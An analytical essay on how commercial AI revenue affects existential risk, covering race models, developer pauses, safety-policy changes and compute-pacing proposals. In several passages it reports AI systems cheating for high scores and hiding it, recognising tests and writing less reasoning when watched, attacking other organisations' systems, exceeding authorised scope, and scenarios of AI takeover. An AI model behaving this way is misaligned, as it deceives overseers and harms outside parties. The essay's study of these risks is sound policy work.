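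One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the total, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and safety work done mainly for other reasons. Even so, the gap between the two figures is so large that governments are probably not yet responding to existential risk as the growth model assumes they eventually will.

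### From general growth to one industry's revenue

Developers spend AI revenue mostly on AI, so it speeds up AI more than other technologies. Dangerous AI therefore arrives earlier relative to safety laws and defences against engineered viruses.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster progress makes catastrophe more likely. Safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and lower the hazard rate in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. Dangerous technology raises the hazard rate in proportion to its level. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

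People who want faster AI progress can reply that AI will speed up everything else, including safety research. An AI that designs better AI might also find flaws in software or develop vaccines. This is a serious argument that f is close to 1 or above it. But much safety work needs time that more AI can't easily replace. Governments have to pass laws, and people have to learn whether they can trust AI systems that check other AI systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects much of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow soon, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). People would then have to rely on AI to review it, and that AI might hide what it was doing.

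Growing wealth is also unlikely to make people safer in time. AI revenue is still too small a share of the world economy to have made the world much richer. Even if it grew along the fast path, AI would need the capabilities before it could earn the money. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, the hazard rate doesn't start falling for 25 years, while some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

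Even then, greater wealth might not make people safer. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the growth model applies to an economy with humans in charge. If AI ran the economy, and its values were fixed before anyone realised that growth was dangerous, it might never take the necessary precautions. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* similarly objects that countries may build dangerous weapons out of fear of their rivals, however rich they are. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in his original paper that growth might fail to prevent a catastrophe if economic activity greatly increased the risk and safety research quickly became less productive.

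The growth models are a good reason to doubt that slowing all technology would make people safer. They offer little support for speeding up AI alone, unless AI progress speeds up safety work by about as much.

### The case for gaining a year or two

Amodei claimed in his September 2026 essay that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. In the illustration, this is true only if s is much higher than 0.1. At 0.1, moving the arrival of dangerous AI from two years to four lowers the chance of being unprepared from 82% to 67%, a useful but modest reduction. Halving the chance with two extra years requires an s of about 0.35. That is plausible if researchers make unusually fast progress shortly before dangerous AI arrives, when they can study nearly dangerous systems and use AI to help with the work. In that case, extra time at that stage may help far more than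 extra time several years earlier.

Opponents reply that the time may not be available. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying a few days before Amodei's essay, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A delay by more careful developers could make the world more dangerous if a less careful one takes the lead. This is a strong argument against one company slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown by everyone. It does not undermine premise 4, since a rival would also be safer if it went more slowly.

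### Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's AI institute and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a much more urgent warning in a November 2026 interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything.

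Christiano says current training methods produce AI that tries to get high scores, sometimes by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating, the AI sometimes learns to hide it better. He doesn't think any single existing approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. In a lecture that month, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not. He expects the real probability to be lower, because people will take some precautions, but still exceptionally high.

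He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without that protection, a developer that noticed its AI becoming dangerous might be unable to slow down, because someone else could steal the technology and carry on. Pausing now would make a later, more important pause possible. Lifland and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after updating their forecasts. They say companies are not on track to align an AI that can take over AI research, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

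The best reason to hesitate over a pause is that it could come too early. Forecasters who think the danger is further off would rather save such a costly measure for when it would do the most good, and people may be less willing to support a second pause if the first seems pointless. Zvi puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year. He is just as critical of plans that need more time, and says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027.

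Part of Christiano's argument could hold even if its timing is wrong. Better protection against theft would still be useful if superintelligence took ten years. A long halt in algorithmic research would be harder to justify in that case, because its drawbacks would start immediately and other researchers would have time to catch up.

### If AI spreads slowly

People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Companies have to reorganise their work around it, regulators and customers have to trust it, and many jobs need physical equipment or knowledge that nobody has written down. Such slow change would give society time to notice accidents and respond, so faster progress in the laboratory would matter much less.

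The strongest reply is Kokotajlo's argument that decisive events may come before AI has changed the economy. If a developer's in-house research produces superintelligence, the slow spread of earlier models will not have given anyone much protection. People who expect slow change can answer that even a very intelligent AI would need factories, money and cooperation to take control, and that these are hard to get quickly. Which side is right depends on how much an AI could do with only computers and the people it persuaded or paid to help it.

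Some researchers with slower forecasts still take the risk seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he and Kokotajlo both thought the world needed a serious plan.

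The rate of progress still matters if dangerous AI is further away. In the illustration, 10% faster progress raises the chance of being unprepared by about 1.5 percentage points if dangerous AI is two years away (from 81.9% to 83.4%). If it is 14 years away, the increase is about 3.3 points (from 24.7% to 28.0%), because the faster pace removes more than a year of preparation instead of about two months. To reject premise 4, someone who expects slow change also has to believe that people will adapt well at any likely speed, or that unprepared societies would be in little danger.

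### What a delay could store up

Some opponents of a pause worry that unused compute would build up during it. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years but chip makers keep working. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, it buys 2.7 times as much by the end. If developers also triple their total compute every year, they end up with 27 times as much. When the ban ends, they could make three years' worth of progress in a few months. People would have less chance to learn from each generation of models before the next arrived, so the delay could make the most dangerous period shorter and more chaotic.

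This is a good objection to a ban that covers only training. Supporters of a pause can reply that it should also cover what developers would store up. *We're not ready*, an earlier proposal, includes important algorithmic discoveries and the chips most useful for large training runs. Developers would resume in small steps and stop again before any step that carried more than a negligible risk of catastrophe. *We're not ready* says that decades of alternating pauses and small steps could plausibly be right. Such a policy would avoid most of the sudden jump, but it would be much harder to enforce than a ban on a few enormous training runs.

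The objection applies less to a slowdown caused by weak revenue. Much less compute accumulates when developers have less money, because they order fewer chips and suppliers build fewer factories. Some could still accumulate if investors had already paid for data centres that customers didn't fill, since a surviving developer could rent them cheaply. Researchers might also keep publishing better algorithms. But if sales stayed weak for several years, developers would probably end up with less compute than if sales had grown, whereas after a ban on training they might have just as much.

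A pause could also slow safety research. Some alignment researchers need to test their ideas on powerful models, and methods that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones. In that case s would fall during a pause, possibly close to zero, and the extra years would achieve little. A participant in the online exchange *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that theoretical alignment work has received very little effort, so progress may be possible without stronger models. The participant adds that if researchers do turn out to need them, developers can resume slowly. This reply works only if people can tell when research has stalled and can end the pause in a controlled way.

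Others fear that a pause would never end. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, this could be disastrous because stagnation would leave humanity permanently exposed to existing dangers. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies expert opinion on AI, thinks a permanent pause is unlikely. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again. If AI is as beneficial as its supporters expect, people will have strong reasons to return to it. She also thinks slowing AI too much would do tiny harm compared with failing to stop dangerous AI. That is true in the illustration if other risks are around 0.1% a year and the delay lasts only a few years, but not if those risks are around 2% a year.

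### Expert estimates of catastrophe

Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones (2025) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and that the average was above 10%. Many of the researchers were experts in building AI rather than in predicting its effects on society. They also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so their views may have changed considerably.

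Recent estimates come mainly from people who are especially worried. Besides Christiano's, they include Lifland's warning, quoted by Zvi, that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi thinks this could realistically happen in 2027 but probably won't. These forecasters don't represent experts as a whole, and many changed their forecasts in response to the same METR assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

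The estimates also describe different outcomes. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems have the final say over what happens on Earth. He thinks many people would probably die in a takeover, but his definition doesn't require it. Some people who talk about losing control mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence. Christiano says none of the estimates, including his own, is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events.

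No large survey seems to have asked experts how the probability of catastrophe depends on the speed of progress or on when advanced AI arrives. A single overall estimate doesn't show this, because a researcher who gives a 10% risk could think it would be 10% at any speed, or 20% if AI arrived in 2028 and 2% if it arrived in 2045. Christiano's 50% estimate is for the fastest path, and he thinks the risk would be lower on a more careful one. But the careful path also includes better security and regulation, so speed may not account for all of the difference.

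A useful survey would have each expert estimate the probability of catastrophe if dangerous AI arrives in 2028 and if it arrives in 2035. It would also have to give a reason for the different dates. If AI arrives early because it was easy to build, many groups may soon be able to build it, which is dangerous for reasons unrelated to revenue. To test premise 4, the survey would have to describe two worlds that have the same technical obstacles but differ in how much money developers have to overcome them.

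## How commercial growth changes the conduct of developers and governments

Revenue can affect risk without changing the speed of progress, by changing how much care developers take and how strictly governments regulate them. For example, two developers could build equally capable models on the same date but expose the world to different amounts of danger if one tested its model for months and the other for days.

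Pausing for safety work costs a company more revenue when it is growing fast. Suppose a two-week pause delays all of a company's later sales by two weeks. If the company is growing 5x a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue at any later date would be about 6% lower than without the pause. If it is growing 1.2x a year, the loss would be less than 1%.

### A model of a race

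In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first.
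4. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

In the AI race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, as long as the victory is safe. If e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, represents how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, skill usually decides the race, but when it is small, a team can easily win by cutting corners.

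The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose

s = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Taking slightly fewer precautions improves a team's chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is high. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but a team with many rivals gives this less weight because it will probably lose anyway.

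If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c / (1 + (n − 1)e), so weaker teams take bigger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team. If it took any more care than that, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. With μ at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
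|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. More knowledge also makes it more likely, which is the model's most surprising result. The ranking of the last two columns can reverse when μ is small, but ignorance is still safest.

### What revenue does to the race

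Higher revenue probably increases enmity between teams by making it more valuable to own the AI. If a safe AI is worth V to a team no matter who builds it, and an extra W if the team owns it, then enmity is e = W / (V + W). When W equals V, e is 0.5. If expected profits then triple W, e rises to 0.75, and the risk with five uninformed teams rises from 20% to 47%.

Shared ownership reduces the enmity between developers. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic, so they would gain if it won. Some of the enmity has little to do with sales. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, attributes the race partly to a belief that the first company with self-improving AI will stay ahead permanently, and partly to leaders who don't trust one another with that much power. The article describes a lasting lead as doubtful.

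Revenue can increase the number of teams by attracting competitors, or reduce it by letting the leaders spend more than most competitors can afford. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted only five companies that had been able to pay for a cutting-edge model, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as the leaders. In the race model, two teams are safer than five, but safety also depends on the size of the lead, and these two companies seem close.

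If revenue gave one developer far more compute than the others, differences in capability would grow and cutting corners would decide fewer races. This corresponds to a larger μ and would lower the risk.

Developers also know more about one another as they grow. Anthropic's listing made its accounts public. In November, OpenAI published internal data on how well its models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this shows competitors where OpenAI stands, as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. In the model of the race, such knowledge increases the danger. But teams in the model can't make agreements, and Pachocki published the data to help developers agree on shared safety standards.

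The model also awards only one prize, at the end of the race. Real developers earn money throughout the race and can lose customers or face lawsuits after smaller accidents, so they have reasons for caution that the teams in the model lack. The model is useful for predicting which changes make a race more dangerous, but its percentages are not estimates for the AI industry.

### Signs of commercial pressure

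Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2025. Its safety framework now allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, 2026).

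These rules closely resemble the equilibrium with public capabilities, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic made its change in a quarter when its run rate more than tripled. But the change is better evidence of racing than of commercial motives, because a developer with no customers might have done the same if it feared a less careful rival.

Price competition could add to the pressure. According to Asianet Newsable, the investor Dan Niles sees price competition increasing and margins falling at both companies while they carry enormous capital commitments. Safeguards cost money because monitoring systems use chips that could serve customers, and models that refuse dangerous requests also lose some harmless business. A company with thin margins has more reason to cut back on both safeguards. But so far there seems to be no public evidence that a frontier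 developer weakened a safeguard because of a price cut.

Anthropic's prospectus contains more direct evidence about its plans. Zvi, who read it closely, says the core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company also acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

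### What the stock-market listing changed

Public shareholders often push companies towards short-term profit, but Anthropic's gained little formal power when it listed in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Two groups control it:

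- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board.
- The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Ordinary shareholders can vote on those matters but can never outvote the founders. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), argues that these shareholders have to rely on the founders to do the right thing, and notes that Anthropic gives no assurance it will achieve its public purpose. According to Zvi, founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, and its members look suited to general oversight rather than to AI safety in particular.

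This structure would make it easier for Anthropic to accept lower profits for safety, but it does not require the founders to do so. They and their staff own shares, and a lower share price would make hiring and raising money more expensive. The listing and the accompanying private placement raised $107.3 billion, which also makes it easier for Anthropic to delay a product without running short of cash.

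### Pauses and a call to slow down

Several decisions in 2026 went against developers' commercial interests, at least in the short term:

- OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month.
- Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.
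- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported.
- On 12 September, six weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted by Chan and Huamani.

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but says that at other times it does not.

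Some of these examples are weaker than they look. OpenAI ended its pause by releasing GPT-6 Astra, even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Rodriguez reports that the model recognised around half of the tests as tests and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 by late November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next model by two months at most. Amodei asked for everyone to slow down, which would set Anthropic back much less than slowing down alone. Zvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow its research only if the rest of the industry does too.

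These cases show that commercial pressure doesn't always override other concerns. They don't show how strong the pressure is, because nobody knows whether OpenAI, with the same models and a tenth of the revenue, would have paused for two months or not at all. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic also followed incidents in which their models attacked or broke into other organisations' systems. Companies may pause after such incidents to avoid lawsuits or regulation, whatever they think about existential risk. Outsiders are more likely to hear about a pause than about a test that a developer skipped.

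If developers spent less time testing models, across many releases, when a rival was about to release one, or if Anthropic's testing times shortened after its listing, that would be much better evidence of commercial pressure than any single decision.

### How revenue could make developers more careful

Many customers will pay for reliability. A bank doesn't want an agent that deletes its records or leaks its clients' details, so a developer that fixes these faults can sell more. In the racing model every precaution slows a team down, but the extra sales pay for precautions of this kind.

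Customers' interests sometimes differ from everyone else's. Customers notice faults in the products they use, but they would not notice a model secretly sabotaging a developer's own research. They may also dislike some precautions. Keeping records of how customers use a model can help a developer catch misuse, but some businesses refuse to let anyone store their data. Zvi lists problems with data retention for the Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter.

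A valuable company also has more to lose from a disaster. Anthropic's reputation depends partly on its chief executive's, and its prospectus lists this as a business risk, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A $2 trillion valuation is a strong reason to guard against accidents that harm customers or lead to lawsuits.

The risk of losing money gives shareholders much less reason to avoid an existential catastrophe than the harm would justify, because they can't lose more than their shares. For the owners of a $2 trillion company, a 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $20 billion. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a 1% chance of everyone in the United States dying is an expected loss of about $34 trillion, or 1,700 times as much. Bond markets don't strengthen the incentive either, because, as Zvi Mowshowitz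 notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Money for safety research

Growing revenue could pay for far more safety research, but no frontier developer seems to publish the share of its revenue or research budget that it spends on safety. The closest thing to a figure is a hypothetical example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project. In the example, a developer uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research (including safety), and 4% for monitoring for misuse.

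Anthropic was spending $39 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If those shares applied to it, about $1.6 billion a year would go to research outside capabilities and $25 billion to capabilities. The $1.6 billion would still be about 16 times what Ord estimated the world spent specifically on existential risk in 2020. But if the shares stay fixed while revenue triples, spending on capabilities triples too. Whether people end up safer depends on which kind of research gains more from extra money.

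Anthropic's shares could also become a major source of money for charities. Employees can pledge shares to charity, and Anthropic's $2 billion charge for matching donations in the third quarter equalled about 12% of its revenue. These donations can go to many causes, and there seems to be no public figure for the part that goes to AI safety. If a tenth of that quarter's matching money went to AI safety, it would be $200 million, twice Ord's figure for 2020.

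Safety groups that rely on these gifts would have more money when Anthropic's share price rose, so they might hesitate to support policies that would lower the price. Employees also vote on certain special matters, and Zvi says their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged. This gives the most generous employees more influence over the company, which might favour caution if they are also the most worried about AI.

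### Elections, lobbying and dependence on AI investment

AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on politics, but with different aims. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a group of political committees that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who want strict AI laws and favours a single national framework over separate state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums leave out lobbying and many other donations. At the late-2026 rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $100 million of revenue in about seven hours, so they could easily spend much more.

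Industry spending did not prevent a backlash against AI. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing. He cites polls in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override his veto. Industry spending could therefore matter a great deal even if it changed only a few votes.

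Governments may protect the industry even without lobbying, because so much investment and savings depend on it. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small amount of computing power to Chinese companies. About a week later, Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips and espionage. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Trump intervened because the stock market had fallen so far. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says Huang's return leaves enforcement of the rule in doubt.

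If Zvi is right, the government was unwilling to let a major AI supplier suffer even when the supplier was under suspicion. But it had just issued a rule that could reduce that supplier's sales, so it is far from completely dependent on the industry. As the industry grows, any slowdown would cost a government more, but a serious AI accident would also do more damage to the economy.

### Moving compute from research to customers

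Many people in the industry say they want to "pace" frontier AI, but few agree on what that means. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try it soon and warns that they will choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean published the AI Futures Project's plan on its blog on 18 November 2026. It has two parts. Developers would regularly disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and would then move most of the compute used for improving capabilities to other work. Their example looks like this:

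| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Watching for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself extremely quickly) by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more lasting. An earlier version of the proposal, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would have made developers use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities.

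Other proposals would slow AI by taxing its use or banning new data centres. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that capping the compute developers use for internal research would be more effective and less harmful. A tax on use could even backfire for a time, because a developer that lost customers could give the freed chips to its researchers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also prefer moving compute away from internal research, but only once automated AI research passes a danger threshold set in advance.

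### Could revenue grow without faster capability?

Revenue could grow under such a cap, at least for a few years. In the example, compute for customers rises 2.7-fold without any new chips. Selling that much more from existing models would probably require lower prices. Revenue would rise by about 40% if each 1% price cut increased use by 1.5%, and by about 90% if it increased use by 3%. Businesses are also still finding uses for existing models, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* forecasts that these uses would support years of growth even if frontier development stopped.

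A developer that accepted the cap alone would soon have outdated models, and models less than six months old have brought in most of Anthropic's sales. The cap is therefore much more attractive if every frontier developer accepts it. Chinese developers might take advantage of an American slowdown. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese developers, and that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying and learning from American models. It concludes that a cap would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that Chinese developers would not necessarily gain the revenue American developers lost.

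The greater difficulty is that revenue would gradually undo the cap, because the 15% limit is a share of a growing total. If sales pay for total compute to triple every year, capabilities research will be back to its present amount of compute after about 1.3 years, or after 2.1 years if total compute only doubles annually. To hold research compute at its initial capped level while the total triples each year, regulators would have to lower the cap from 15% to 5% after one year and to under 2% after two.

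Ending the cap would also be risky, because developers could switch chips from customers to research almost immediately. Raising research's share of compute from 15% back to 64% would more than quadruple the compute used for research. But less unused progress would build up under the cap than under a ban on training runs alone, because the cap also slows the search for better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers this a major advantage, partly because a rival could steal unused algorithms.

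### Checking that developers comply

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, each developer would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and for how long. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it said did not improve capabilities. An outside auditor would verify the report. Eventually the figures would appear in financial disclosures or fall under a specific law, so that a company could face penalties for reporting false figures.

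A developer could cheat by hiding chips from the auditor, renting compute through another company or labelling capabilities work as something else. It could also have a customer generate training data with its model and sell the data back, which would look like ordinary sales in the accounts. Under the August version of the plan, developers would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

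Safety research is especially hard to separate from capabilities research because a method that makes a model more obedient often makes it more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as capabilities work. They think restricting some harmless research would do much less harm than letting a developer relabel dangerous research as safety work. The August version would instead make developers publish most of the code and results from their safety compute. A company could still use that compute for capabilities research, but its competitors would get the published discoveries for free.

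Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown when developers have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that reported using 15% for capabilities, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. Higher revenue makes this gap more serious, because 6% of a larger total is more compute and the reward for winning is greater.

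Two alternatives rely less on classifying research. The first would forbid developers to use their newest models for AI research until the models were several months old. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think a cap on research compute is about as good as this delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under the second, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* by two of its proposers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, factories would spend perhaps ten years making only chips that can run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Developers could then keep adding customers and chips without increasing their ability to train models, but someone would still have to monitor the chips that can already train frontier models.
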